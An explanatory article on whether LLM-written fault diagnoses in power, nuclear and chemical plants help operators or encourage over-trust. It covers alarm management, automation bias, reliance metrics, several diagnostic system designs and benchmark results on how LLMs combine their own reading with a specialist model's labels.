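# Machine-written fault diagnoses for industrial operators: aid to human oversight or source of over-trust

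## What is a natural-language diagnosis, and what is an operator meant to do with it?

A natural-language diagnosis is a machine-written statement, in ordinary sentences, of what fault has occurred in an industrial plant, why it occurred, and often what to do about it. Power plants, electricity grids, chemical works and water utilities have used fault-detection software for decades, but most of it outputs a number, a code or a label. Newer systems add a large language model (LLM), which has learned from large amounts of text to write replies to the text and data it receives. The LLM takes in sensor readings and alarms and writes an explanation that reads much like a note from an experienced colleague.

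The reader is often an operator, the person who monitors and controls the process, usually from a control room. The text may help the operator oversee the plant, or it may lead them to accept a diagnosis that reads well but is wrong. The outcome depends a good deal on the job the operator already has.

### The control room and its alarms

Automatic controllers hold the temperatures, pressures, flows and levels of a modern plant near their set values. The operator watches the readings on screens and steps in when something goes wrong. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) drew on laboratory studies of vigilance to argue that even highly motivated people can keep effective watch for only about half an hour when little is happening on the display. Plants therefore rely on alarms to do this monitoring.

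An alarm is a sound, a visual signal and a short message about a problem that needs the operator to act, generally because a measurement has crossed a set limit. That is roughly the definition in *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), a guide from the Institution of Chemical Engineers' Safety Centre. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, a page from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, adds that every alarm should have a defined response and leave the operator enough time to carry it out.

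The IChemE Safety Centre expects an operator to need about ten minutes per alarm to assess the situation, act, and see the measurement start returning to normal. An alarm flood, in which alarms arrive faster than an operator can read and act on them, begins at more than ten alarms in ten minutes, which leaves less than a minute for each. A flood also makes the cause harder to identify. When a pump stops, the flow behind it falls, a tank level drops and a temperature climbs, and each change sets off its own alarm. The cause then appears in the list among its consequences, often with the same priority. Operators may well abandon the list then and look for the cause some other way.

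Staff at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, faced a barrage of alarms for five hours before the explosion of 24 July 1994. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists other problems they faced. A control valve was shut while the control system showed it open, and the screens gave no overview of the process. People also tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

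An emergency like that involves detecting a fault, diagnosing it and choosing a response. Detection means noticing that something is abnormal, and diagnosis means finding the cause. An alarm detects a fault but doesn't identify its cause. For example, a low-flow alarm can come from a failing pump, a half-closed valve, a clogged filter, a leak or a faulty flow meter. Some responses need no diagnosis. Bainbridge noted that the plant can shut down automatically where doing so is simple and cheap, and failures that unfold within seconds require an automatic response. Written diagnoses matter when someone has minutes or longer to think and the right action depends on the cause.

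### An alarm explanation and a maintenance report

Two rather different products go by the name of natural-language diagnosis. An alarm explanation appears next to the alarm, and the operator reads it within seconds or minutes. Here is an invented example:

> Cooling-water flow to reactor R-2 is low and has fallen 18% in the past 40 minutes. The steady decline is consistent with internal damage to pump P-201. Start standby pump P-202 and take P-201 out of service for inspection.

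In this invented case the pump is healthy, but the flow meter is drifting, so its reading falls while the real flow stays the same. The water temperature and motor current would reveal the error. If less water were passing the reactor, it would come out warmer, and the pump would normally draw less current. Neither reading has changed, and neither appears in the text. An operator who follows the advice switches from one healthy pump to another. The flow reading stays low because the meter sits in the pipe that both pumps feed, so the alarm continues and the switch has disturbed the cooling system.

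A maintenance report has several readers, who take hours or days over it. Another invented example:

> The monthly review of pump P-201 found that vibration at the drive-end bearing has doubled since early March, from 2.1 to 4.2 mm/s. The frequency pattern matches early bearing wear. Flow and motor current are normal. Replace the bearing at the planned stop in week 19 and repeat the vibration measurement weekly until then.

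A maintenance diagnosis may go first to a monitoring engineer, then to a planner who has to find the parts and the working hours, then to the technician who opens the pump. Any of them can go back to the data or take a fresh measurement, which the operator with the low-flow alarm doesn't have time to do. For example, *Trustworthiness and Trust* (Yamani, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) discusses VIPER, an Idaho National Laboratory tool that gathers plant data, work orders and condition reports so that nuclear plant staff can plan repairs before equipment fails. An engineer who finds a discrepancy in one of its reports can look into it on a separate diagnostics screen.

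### What the builders hope for, and what could go wrong

Builders of these systems hope that operators will understand faults sooner and be able to question the machine's reasoning, whereas older software gave them only a label. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, describes a system by Akshay Dave, Tat Nghia Nguyen and Richard Vilim of Argonne National Laboratory that combines a physics-based diagnostic program with GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. The program finds the fault, and the language model explains the result in words and answers questions about it. In a demonstration on a liquid-sodium test facility, staff added a false 10°C to the output of one temperature sensor. The program detected the inconsistency after about a minute and traced it to that sensor. When asked, the language model explained why the other candidate faults did not fit.

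As in the pump example, the fault was a bad sensor, but this time the diagnosis correctly identified it. This was a single planted fault, and the article does not report measuring whether operators understood the plant any sooner.

The worry is that operators will not check a diagnosis that is fluent but names the wrong cause. Yamani and colleagues imagine operators asking about the state of a nuclear plant through a chat window. If the answer is false, operators who miss the error may draw wrong conclusions about the plant, and those who spot it may trust the tool less next time. The error is easy to miss because language models state fabrications in the same confident, well-formed sentences as facts. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point this out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, and add that readers therefore come to treat polished writing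 as a sign of reliability. The low-flow message, for example, would read the same if the pump really were failing.

### What it takes to disagree

Human oversight here means that an operator can find out when a diagnosis is wrong and act accordingly. This takes information, time, skill and authority, and a plant can easily provide some of these without the others.

The operator needs relevant readings from outside the diagnosis, such as the water temperature and motor current in the pump example, and needs to see how the machine reached its answer. Bainbridge argued that a computer under human supervision should decide by methods, and at a pace, that the operator can follow, even when other methods would be more efficient. Otherwise an operator who disagrees cannot trace the steps back to find where the disagreement starts. A written explanation solves this problem only if it is faithful,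 meaning that it states the reasons that actually produced the diagnosis and not reasons that merely sound right.

Operators also need time and effort to check whether a diagnosis is correct. In the pump example, someone who knows which two readings to look at can check with a glance. Checking takes much more time and effort during an alarm flood, or for someone who has just sat down. Bainbridge observed that operators who controlled a plant by hand would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A person who has to take over quickly from automatic control has not had that time and acts on minimal information. Bainbridge also cited a 1980 study in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operator still made the decisions and checking the computer added to the workload.

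Bainbridge's point that skill fades without use may be the most awkward part of her argument for anyone who installs a diagnostic assistant. Operators learn how a process behaves by working with it and seeing the results. An operator who follows advice gets no practice in working out the answer, so a system that is nearly always right could weaken the operator's ability to notice when it is wrong. Bainbridge was writing decades before language models, but the mechanism does not depend on the kind of machine. She was reasoning from psychology and the process control of her day, and her paper is more an argument than a test.

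Authority is the easiest of the four to overlook. An operator who suspects the flow meter must be free to leave the pump alone, or to shut the unit down, without having to prove the diagnosis wrong first. Ibrahim and colleagues say that misplaced reliance can arise when organisations treat AI systems as authoritative, because staff conclude that checking is impossible or unnecessary.

### Bias, complacency and reliance

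Psychologists named these failures while studying earlier kinds of automation, mainly in aviation. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on hiring software, quotes the usual formal definition, by Mosier and colleagues, in which automated cues become "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on machine advice that is wrong, as when an operator swaps the healthy pump because the machine recommended it. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not report it. For example, if the pump really is failing but the meter sticks at its normal value, no alarm sounds, and the operator assumes the pump is fine and never looks at the temperature.

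Complacency is checking an automated system less often than its reliability warrants. A very reliable system warrants few checks, so checking it rarely is not necessarily complacent. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which presents a questionnaire for measuring the trait, notes that most definitions also require some harm to performance. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments up to then, reported complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices, so experience offers little protection. Complacency appeared when other tasks competed for attention, as they normally do in a control room when something goes wrong.

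Overreliance is accepting machine output when it is wrong. It is a behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude, and people can rely on advice they don't trust. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank customer who distrusts an adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option. An operator in the middle of an alarm flood may follow a written diagnosis for the same reason, having nothing else to go on. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who reported relying more on an AI system followed its advice more often, but the correlation was moderate (0.425), and the self-reports accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour. A survey that finds operators sceptical of a tool is therefore weak evidence of how they will use it.

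### Counting appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance is accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The obvious measure is how often people end up agreeing with right advice and disagreeing with wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues objected that this gives credit for coincidence, because in many cases the person had already reached the machine's answer alone. Their method has the person record an answer, see the advice, and then give a final answer. They set aside every case in which the advice merely confirmed the first answer, and compute two shares from what remains:

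- Relative AI reliance is the share of correct advice accepted by people who were first wrong.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of wrong advice rejected by people who were first right.

The table below shows invented results for two operators who face the same 20 faults. When an operator and the machine are both wrong at the start, they name the same wrong cause.

| First diagnosis | Machine's diagnosis | Final diagnosis | Operator A | Operator B |
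|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | 6 | 6 |
| wrong | right | right | 6 | 4 |
| wrong | right | wrong | 2 | 4 |
| right | wrong | right | 1 | 3 |
| right | wrong | wrong | 3 | 1 |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 2 | 2 |
| Total | | | 20 | 20 |

Operator A was initially wrong and received correct advice in 8 cases, and accepted the advice in 6 of them, so A's relative AI reliance is 6/8, or 75%. A was initially right and received wrong advice in 4 cases, and rejected the advice in 1 of them, so A's relative self-reliance is 1/4, or 25%. Operator B's relative AI reliance is 4/8, or 50%, and B's relative self-reliance is 3/4, or 75%.

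Both operators start with 10 correct diagnoses and finish with 13, so accuracy alone does not distinguish them. A switches to the machine's answer in three quarters of these disagreements whether the machine is right or wrong, so A is not telling good advice from bad. B switches in half of them when the machine is right and in a quarter when it is wrong. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which applies the same two measures to advice from language models, divides the switching rate when the machine is right by the rate when it is wrong. A scores 1, the same as random switching, and B scores 2. Schemmer and colleagues' standard for appropriate reliance requires person and machine together to do better than either alone. Neither operator meets it, because the machine by itself had 14 right.

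In Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, people recruited online judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice that was wrong half the time by design. The 100 who saw the advice without any explanation gave up a wrong answer for correct advice 29.59% of the time (relative AI reliance). They kept a correct answer against wrong advice 71.87% of the time (relative self-reliance), which means they gave it up about 28% of the time. Schemmer and colleagues took the 71.87% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but participants switched about as often when the advice was wrong as when it was correct, so they look more like stubborn versions of operator A.

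Judging hotel reviews is very different from diagnosing a fault in a cooling circuit, and the wider evidence has the same limit. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively, and 20 of them used lay people or crowd workers. The measures also miss omission errors, because there is no advice to accept or reject, and they count every mistake equally, whether it leads to an unnecessary pump change or the loss of a reactor's cooling. They also need a recorded first answer, which operators do not normally write down before reading a message. Asking for one changes the behaviour under study, because a person who has committed to a cause has already done some of the thinking. Some designers add that step to make people think before they accept advice, and call it cognitive forcing.

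## How does a machine turn sensor readings into a written diagnosis?

A system that writes diagnoses has to identify the fault and then describe it in sentences. An LLM can do both, or it can describe a fault that another program has identified. That choice largely determines which mistakes reach the operator. There are four main designs, and many systems combine them.

| Design | What makes the diagnosis | What writes the text |
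|---|---|---|
| Direct diagnosis | An LLM, from a text summary of the sensor data | The same LLM |
| Explainer | A specialist model | An LLM that receives the specialist model's result |
| Tool-calling agent | Diagnostic programs that an LLM chooses and runs, with the LLM combining their results | The same LLM |
| Document retrieval | An LLM, from manuals and past work orders that a search finds | The same LLM |

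A specialist model is a diagnostic program for one kind of equipment or process. It uses physics, statistics or machine learning, and it outputs a fault label without an explanation.

The drifting flow meter in the invented pump example is a useful test of each design because only the water temperature and the motor current reveal the drift.

### Direct diagnosis

A large plant produces far more readings than an LLM can usefully take in, so other software first condenses them into a short text. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) does this for a simulated acetone plant. Every half minute, a monitoring program reads 34 measurements and the outputs of eight controllers. It uses principal component analysis, a statistical method that learns from normal operation how these 42 values usually rise and fall together.

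The program then calculates two numbers. The first, T², measures how far the plant has moved from its average along the usual patterns, as it would if production rose well above the normal range. The second, Q, measures what the usual patterns cannot reproduce:

Q = the sum, over all 42 values, of (actual value − value reconstructed from the usual patterns)²

Both use standardised values, so a pressure in bar and a temperature in kelvin can be compared on the same scale. A drifting flow meter would raise Q, because the flow reading would fall without the changes in temperature and motor current that normally go with it.

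The program confirms a fault when either number stays above its limit for three samples in a row, and it ranks the 42 values by how much each contributed. These results indicate that something is wrong and roughly where, but not the cause. In one version, an LLM supplies the cause. It receives the two numbers, the largest contributors, the active alarms, the pump states, the recent trends and a catalogue of known faults. It must rank faults from the catalogue, give evidence for and against each, and suggest checks an operator could make.

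The catalogue keeps the LLM from inventing a fault the plant cannot have. If a real fault is missing from the catalogue, though, the LLM will report it as a similar fault. Asking for contrary evidence could help in the flow meter case, since a normal water temperature counts against a failing pump. But the LLM writes that evidence itself, and it can misread a number or leave one out.

Vyas and Mercangöz treat the LLM's diagnosis as an unproven hypothesis. When their software checks a proposed action against recorded evidence, it does not count the LLM's own statements as evidence. They tested the system on 20 fault scenarios without operators and scored it on plant stops and lost money, so their results do not show how often the diagnosis was right.

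Another way to help the LLM is to give it the expected readings. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes a test rig where GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, receives current measurements along with a digital twin's predictions. A digital twin is a simulation that runs alongside the real equipment. In the case study, GPT-4o requested more information when a situation was ambiguous. This is desirable, but a case study of a model's answers cannot show that operators make better decisions with them.

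Direct diagnosis is easy to set up and can handle combinations of symptoms that nobody programmed. But it has little to stop a wrong diagnosis, because the same LLM picks the cause and writes the argument for it. It also depends on what the summary includes. If the summary mentions only the falling flow and omits the normal water temperature, the LLM will probably name the pump as the cause.

### The explainer and Argonne's PRO-AID

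The Argonne system that traced a planted error to one temperature sensor uses separate programs to diagnose a fault and to explain it in writing. Dave, Nguyen and Vilim (2024), in *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems*, connected GPT-4 to PRO-AID, a diagnostic program Argonne had developed years earlier.

PRO-AID contains equations that a healthy plant must satisfy, such as the conservation of mass and energy. It puts the sensor readings into each equation and calculates the difference between the two sides, called the residual. In a healthy plant the residual stays near zero, apart from measurement noise.

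The demonstration took place on the circuit that purifies liquid sodium at Argonne's Mechanisms Engineering Test Loop. Part of that circuit is a heat exchanger in which hot sodium on its way to a filter warms the purified sodium coming back. If the flows on both sides are equal and no heat escapes, the energy balance reduces to this:

residual = temperature drop on the hot side − temperature rise on the cold side

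Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hot side cools by 100°C and the cold side warms by 100°C, so the residual is zero. Staff then add 10°C to the reading at the hot side's outlet, as they did in the demonstration. The hot side now seems to cool by only 90°C, and the residual becomes −10°C.

One residual is not enough to locate the fault, because an error in any of the four temperature sensors could have caused it. PRO-AID therefore calculates several residuals from overlapping groups of sensors. For some of them, it replaces a real sensor's reading with a "virtual" one calculated from other readings. Each possible fault affects some residuals and not others, and this pattern is the fault's signature.

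When the staff planted the real error, five residuals moved far enough from zero to rule out noise. All five used both the altered sensor, TC 117, and the same flow meter, so a list of disturbed residuals would not have shown which of the two was faulty. PRO-AID compares the whole pattern, including the residuals that stay at zero, and the pattern matched a fault in TC 117.

The next component, which Dave and colleagues call the Symbolic Engine, stores a graph that links every residual to its related sensors, components and faults. It also calculates statistics from recent sensor data, then selects which information to give GPT-4. The version of GPT-4 they used, now an old model, could take in only about 12 pages of text, so some selection was unavoidable.

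The engine controls the LLM's input. Dave and colleagues describe this as constraining its output, but their paper describes no step that compares GPT-4's finished sentences with the graph. Argonne National Laboratory went further in its press release *Smart Diagnostics*, writing that the constraint "acts to eliminate hallucinations" (statements the model makes up). The paper does not count hallucinations with or without the engine.

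GPT-4 then answered three kinds of question. When asked for the fault, it correctly named the sensor and listed the five residuals and their associated sensors. When asked why PRO-AID had ruled out the other faults, it replied that they would have disturbed a different set of residuals. That is true, but the answer did not give the pattern for any other fault, so an operator could not check it. The answer also listed F1 to F4 and F7 to F9 as the rejected faults and F6 as the diagnosis. The paper does not explain why F5 is missing.

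The third kind of question concerned the data from a single sensor, and GPT-4's explanations here are doubtful. For TC 117, a faulty sensor, it reported a sudden rise in the average and spread of the readings and a change in their frequencies, and concluded that there might be a fault. For TC 119, a healthy sensor, it also reported a rising average, a growing spread and a change in frequencies. It wrote that these readings were "becoming less consistent", but concluded that the sensor was "operating normally".

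Both verdicts were right. The rise in TC 117 was more sudden, which may be the real difference, but GPT-4 does not make that argument in its text on TC 119. GPT-4 also had access to PRO-AID's diagnosis, so it may have taken the faulty sensor from there and written reasons to fit. An operator could not tell this from the answer, so faithfulness is hard to judge even when the diagnosis is correct.

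An explainer prevents the LLM from choosing the cause, as long as the LLM repeats the label it receives from the specialist model, but it doesn't correct a wrong label. If the specialist model has no signature for a drifting flow meter and reports a failing pump, the LLM will explain the failing pump as fluently as it would a correct diagnosis. The LLM can also add a false reason to a correct label. FaultExplainer, which writes explanations alongside a statistical fault detector for chemical processes, is one of the few systems with measured error rates.

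### Operator studies and later work at Argonne

No operators took part in the 2024 demonstration. On its PRO-AID page, Argonne National Laboratory reports studies with nuclear plant operators in a full-scope simulator, and equipment monitoring with data from two US nuclear utilities. Argonne advertises the written explanations on the same page, but neither the studies nor the monitoring is evidence for them.

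At least some of the operator studies were done before GPT-4 existed. In the summer of 2016, licensed operators worked with a prototype of the Computerized Operator Support System, which included PRO-AID. *Computerized operator support system and human performance in the control room*, which Vilim and colleagues presented in 2017, describes the prototype in a full-scale control-room simulator. According to *Computerized Operator Support System Phase II Development*, operators who saw a demonstration responded positively and expected the system to be an effective aid. Their opinion is useful, but it doesn't measure how well they diagnosed faults.

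Since 2024 Argonne has also used language models to set up the diagnostic program, PRO-AID, which needs a description of how the plant's pumps, pipes and sensors connect. A model that reads images can now draft that description from the plant's piping and instrumentation diagram. The programme of a 2025 American Nuclear Society meeting lists a talk on the general method by Dave, Nguyen, Vilim and two colleagues. This saves a good deal of work, but a misread connection would put a false equation into PRO-AID and carry the model's error into the physics-based diagnosis.

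Others at the laboratory are also working on assistants. *Developing a Natural Language Assistant for Operations and Maintenance in Nuclear Systems* (Clifford, Kultgen and Heifetz, 2025) covers maintenance as well as operation. Kultgen had helped Dave and colleagues obtain the sodium data.

### Agents that run diagnostic tools

An explainer describes one result it receives, while an agent is an LLM that can run other programs, read their output and decide what to run next. Liang and Sin (2026), in *A Large Language Model Enhanced Fault Diagnosis Framework for Chemical Processes*, built an agent for the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers have used since the 1990s to compare diagnostic methods.

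The operator asks the agent what is wrong with a given sample of plant data. The agent runs a neural network that takes in 52 process variables and returns a probability for each fault. What happens next depends on the highest probability:

- At 0.95 or above, the agent reports that fault in a short, confident answer.
- Below 0.95, the agent runs an ensemble, a group of similar networks trained on different parts of the data. It then reports the most likely fault together with the alternatives and adds a chart.

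The confidence figure comes from the neural network, so the LLM does not have to judge its own certainty. The rule works well when the network is wrong and unsure, but if the network gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.97, the agent never runs the second tool and the operator gets the short, confident version. The ensemble is also a limited check because its members, which all have the same structure and learned from the same simulated plant, may well make the same mistakes.

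In a sample report printed by Liang and Sin, the agent, running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, named fault 15 as the most likely, at around 30%, and listed fault 21 (29.17%) and fault 9 (11.84%) as alternatives. The true fault was one of the alternatives, so the report earned half a point for accuracy. A second LLM, which had been given the right answer, rated the report 5 out of 5 for quality.

Liang and Sin count this as a success because the report stated that the diagnosis was uncertain. They are right on that point, since presenting fault 15 as certain would have been much worse. But the report advised checking for "symptoms related to both" of the leading faults without naming any. An operator would have had to look up what faults 15 and 21 are, and then which readings distinguish them. That hardly seems to deserve full marks for helping someone decide, and no operator was asked whether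 it helped.

None of the ten LLMs scored above about 0.83 for accuracy, even those that followed the tool rule every time. Liang and Sin conclude that the diagnostic tools limit accuracy. The 0.83 figure includes half points, and they chose 50 of the 100 samples because the diagnosis was uncertain, so it does not predict how often such an agent would be right in a plant.

### A knowledge graph for a feedwater system

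The tool can also search a map of the plant. *Complex System Diagnostics Using a Knowledge Graph-Informed and Large Language Model-Enhanced Framework* (2025) applies this approach to a nuclear plant's auxiliary feedwater system, which supplies water to the steam generators when the main supply fails, so the reactor can still get rid of its heat.

GPT-4 first converts the system's documentation into a knowledge graph, a network that records which components each function depends on. When a user asks a question, an LLM agent classifies it as a request for a diagnosis or for a general explanation. For a diagnosis, the agent runs a tool that follows the links in the graph, either up from a failed component to the functions the plant has lost, or down from a lost function to the components that could have caused the loss. The LLM then puts the result into words.

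In a hypothetical system, two pumps draw from one tank, and either pump is enough. The graph search would find that the system can still perform its function if one pump is lost, but not if the tank or both pumps are lost. The tool follows the same logic every time, whereas an LLM answering from memory might not.

Errors in the graph can carry over into the diagnosis. If GPT-4 left out the tank when it processed the documents, the tool cannot identify the tank as the cause, but its answer will still look complete. If GPT-4 invented a link, the tool will follow it as if it were real. A human expert can check the graph once, before anyone uses it, which is an advantage over checking every answer during an emergency.

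The evaluation covered the construction of the graph and 60 questions, which tested whether the agent recognised the type of question, chose the right tool and gave it the right inputs. These steps are necessary, but getting them right does not show that the agent would find the cause of a real fault.

Tools stop an LLM from making up calculations and probabilities, provided it runs them and reports the results accurately. It can still choose the wrong tool, give it the wrong sensor or time period, misreport its result, or trust a tool that is wrong. With the drifting flow meter, an agent that has a good heat-balance program can still misdiagnose the fault if it stops after a trend analysis that points to the pump.

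### Writing from manuals and work orders

An LLM may learn from general training how pumps fail, but not which valve someone replaced last month. *From Detection to Action* (2026) argues that LLM agents need knowledge of the particular plant, and that this knowledge is scattered across interlock lists, operating limits, maintenance records and simulation models.

A typical retrieval system splits such documents into short passages and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the question, or a description of the alarm, in the same way. Then it finds the passages whose numbers are closest and gives them to the LLM, which writes an answer from them.

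Having the LLM write from retrieved documents can prevent invented part numbers, settings and procedures, if the search finds the right document and the LLM sticks to it. The reader can also check the diagnosis against the source, which is practical for a maintenance planner but rarely for an operator in an alarm flood.

Faults described in similar words can have different causes. Suppose the plant has three old work orders that record low cooling-water flow and a replaced pump. The search will find all three, and the LLM will probably recommend a new pump. But the work orders only record what technicians did, and the flow meter may have been the problem each time. An outdated manual causes the same kind of error, and a fault that has never occurred has no work order to find.

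Vyas and Mercangöz's system starts its search of a plant knowledge graph from the three highest-ranked initial diagnoses, so a wrong diagnosis can lead it to information about the wrong equipment. The system reduces this risk by also starting from the alarms and the most unusual measurements.

### What is in use and what is a prototype

The nuclear documents from Argonne describe PRO-AID being used in simulators, on a test facility and on utilities' data, but not in a working control room where operators receive its LLM explanations.

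Laboratories have built several prototypes for power grids. The best documented is eGridGPT, from the National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), since renamed the National Laboratory of the Rockies. In 2024, NREL described its first report on the system as the first research effort to apply LLMs to decision making in the grid control room. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) gives alarm floods as one reason for building eGridGPT. It estimates that operators in Texas could have faced more than 100,000 alarms a day during the winter storm of February 2021, compared with about 1,000 on an average day.

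eGridGPT is a tool-calling agent. If an operator asks for a stability study, it can write a short program that runs the simulation, and if the result shows outages spreading, it can run another study to look for a remedy. A digital twin of the grid then tests the recommendation, which is one of the automatic checks that designers add after an LLM has produced its answer.

The laboratory has also built an alarm assistant, SEA-IT. Kroposki's *Generative AI for Grid Operations* gives a worked example in which many substations stop sending measurements, lines become overloaded and the frequency falls. SEA-IT links these alarms to a possible shortage of generation, offers the operator a yes-or-no choice at several steps and brings up the relevant emergency procedure. Choi's *Control Room of the Future* (2026) reports that the tool runs on a local AI model and has federal funding. It lists the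 lack of training data and the handling of rare events among the obstacles to adoption. Neither presentation names a utility that uses SEA-IT.

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body that works with utilities, has put its alarm assistant, aLLarMa, on a public test site. Users ask about grid alarms in plain English and receive a table, a diagram and an LLM explanation. EPRI's *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026) says that the tool recently began suggesting basic actions. EPRI keeps the operational data separate from the LLM and claims that its guardrails "eliminate hallucinations", but the presentation gives no error figures. Even with this separation, the LLM could still misunderstand a question and explain correct data that answer a different one. Argonne National Laboratory's grid agent, GridMind, also runs analysis tools and discusses the results in ordinary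 language.

Grid operators describe more modest uses. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, already uses machine learning to forecast how much charge batteries hold and how much power large flexible customers will draw. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) lists LLM support for operators, and LLM searches of manuals and maintenance schedules, only as potential uses. This may be changing, as OATI's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, an article from a company that sells grid software, reports "real deployment experience" from a 2026 panel that included the California grid operator. The panel covered generative AI across grid operations, so the article is weak evidence that anyone relies on written fault diagnoses.

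Security rules also affect which LLM a control room can use. According to Kroposki's slides, the North American rules for protecting critical grid systems currently allow no cloud service, while ERCOT describes its ability to use the cloud as limited. Liang and Sin note that many critical chemical facilities keep their control networks off the internet. Such plants need an LLM that runs on site. In Liang and Sin's test, the downloadable models generally followed the tool rule less reliably and wrote worse reports than the commercial ones. The models they compared, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, are now well behind the best available, so a plant choosing a local model today would have to repeat the test.

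## How often are the diagnoses wrong, and what do the errors look like?

Most available error rates for machine diagnoses come from simulated plants, laboratory recordings and quizzes, and measure the models alone, before any operator reads the result. In the most detailed recent test, current LLMs misdiagnosed about a third of the runs of a simulated chemical plant when they had only the data, and just under a quarter when they also saw a specialist model's diagnosis. The specialist model alone misdiagnosed a sixth.

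### The Tennessee Eastman process

That simulated plant is the Tennessee Eastman process, which Downs and Vogel published in 1993. It has a reactor, a condenser, a compressor, a separator and a stripper, which turn several feeds into liquid products. Sensors record 41 measurements, and the control system adjusts 12 settings, including valve positions. Researchers can switch on any of 21 faults, such as the loss of a feed, warmer cooling water or a sticking valve. They know the cause of 15 of these faults, a certainty that is rare in test cases from real plants.

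The control system keeps working during a fault and partly hides it. For example, when the supply pressure of one feed drops, the controller opens the feed valve further. The flow then falls less than it otherwise would, while pressures fall in the reactor, separator and stripper. Diagnosing the fault means inferring its cause from these side effects.

Even programs built for this plant make many mistakes. The single neural network in Liang and Sin's agent correctly identified 68.04% of difficult faults, and the ensemble identified 73.67%. An LLM that accurately reports the ensemble's result would therefore give a wrong diagnosis in more than a quarter of the difficult cases.

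### Seven LLMs with a second opinion

Kim (2026), in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, tested whether LLMs make good use of a specialist model's diagnosis. The test covered seven current LLMs and five datasets: three sets of bearing vibrations, the Tennessee Eastman process, and data from a machine that etches metal on semiconductor wafers. Each LLM answered three times for each case:

1. It read a summary of the data and chose a diagnosis from a fixed list.
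2. It received exactly the same prompt again. LLMs sometimes change an answer for no reason, and this call measured how often.
3. It received the same prompt with one added line that gave an outside diagnosis.

Kim fixed the procedure for the main test before running it. The test used 150 Tennessee Eastman runs, 25 of normal operation and 25 of each of five faults. The specialist model was a simple statistical classifier trained on 300 other runs. The table gives the results, with averages over the seven LLMs. The last column is calculated from Kim's counts.

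| Source of the diagnosis | Correct overall | False alarms in healthy runs | Wrong diagnoses in faulty runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM alone | 64.67% | 4.6% | 41.5% |
| LLM shown the specialist's label | 77.43% | 9.7% | 25.1% |
| Specialist alone | 83.33% | 56.0% | 8.8% |
| Perfect chooser between LLM and specialist | 92.76% | 2.3% | 8.2% |

Giving the LLMs the specialist's label raised their accuracy by 12.8 points, but they were still 5.9 points less accurate than the specialist (95% interval 0.7 to 12.0). Showing operators the specialist's label without the LLM would have been more accurate overall.

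Overall accuracy doesn't show that the specialist and the LLMs make very different errors, though. The specialist raised a false alarm in 14 of the 25 healthy runs, a rate no control room would tolerate for long. The LLMs rarely raised false alarms, but they misdiagnosed far more of the real faults. The better choice depends on the consequences of false alarms and missed faults at the particular plant.

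The perfect chooser is a hypothetical calculation that counts a case as correct if either the LLM alone or the specialist got it right. Its high score shows that each was right on some cases the other got wrong, and that the LLMs made only partial use of this.

Seven LLMs and 150 runs give 1,050 combined diagnoses, of which 237 were wrong. Kim separates two ways in which the LLMs chose the wrong source:

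- In 295 cases the specialist was right and the LLM had been wrong. The LLM failed to use the correct label in 140 of them (47.5%), which Kim calls missed corrections.
- In 99 cases the LLM had been right and the specialist was wrong. The LLM gave up its correct answer in 15 of them (15.2%), which Kim calls harmful acceptances.

Most of the other errors came from cases in which both sources were already wrong. In 14 of the 15 harmful acceptances, the plant was healthy and the LLM copied the specialist's false report of a sticking condenser valve. When Kim only repeated the prompt in the 99 cases, no LLM switched to the specialist's wrong label, so random variation probably doesn't explain the harmful acceptances.

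### Stubborn models and obedient ones

Kim also scored each LLM on two measures from Schemmer and colleagues, with the LLM receiving advice in place of a human. Relative AI reliance is how often it accepts correct advice, and relative self-reliance is how often it rejects wrong advice.

| LLM | Correct alone | Correct with the label | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
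| Claude Opus 5.5 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.7% | 82.0% | 9 of 25 | 15 of 15 |
| Kimi K3 | 62.7% | 74.7% | 22 of 46 | 13 of 15 |
| Qwen 3.8 | 62.0% | 68.0% | 9 of 47 | 15 of 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 60.7% | 78.0% | 29 of 46 | 8 of 12 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.7% | 72.0% | 30 of 58 | 15 of 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 52.7% | 84.0% | 56 of 58 | 3 of 12 |

Claude Sonnet 5 was the weakest at reading the data but had the best combined score, one run ahead of the specialist, because it copied the specialist almost every time. On its own, Claude Opus 5.5 did as well as the specialist, but it then used none of the corrections available to it. No LLM was good at both accepting correct labels and rejecting wrong ones. Some of the counts are small, so the ranking could easily change in another test.

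A plant that added Sonnet 5 to this specialist would pay for a system that mostly repeats the specialist's label, including its false alarms, while Opus 5.5 would give it a second reader that never changed its diagnosis.

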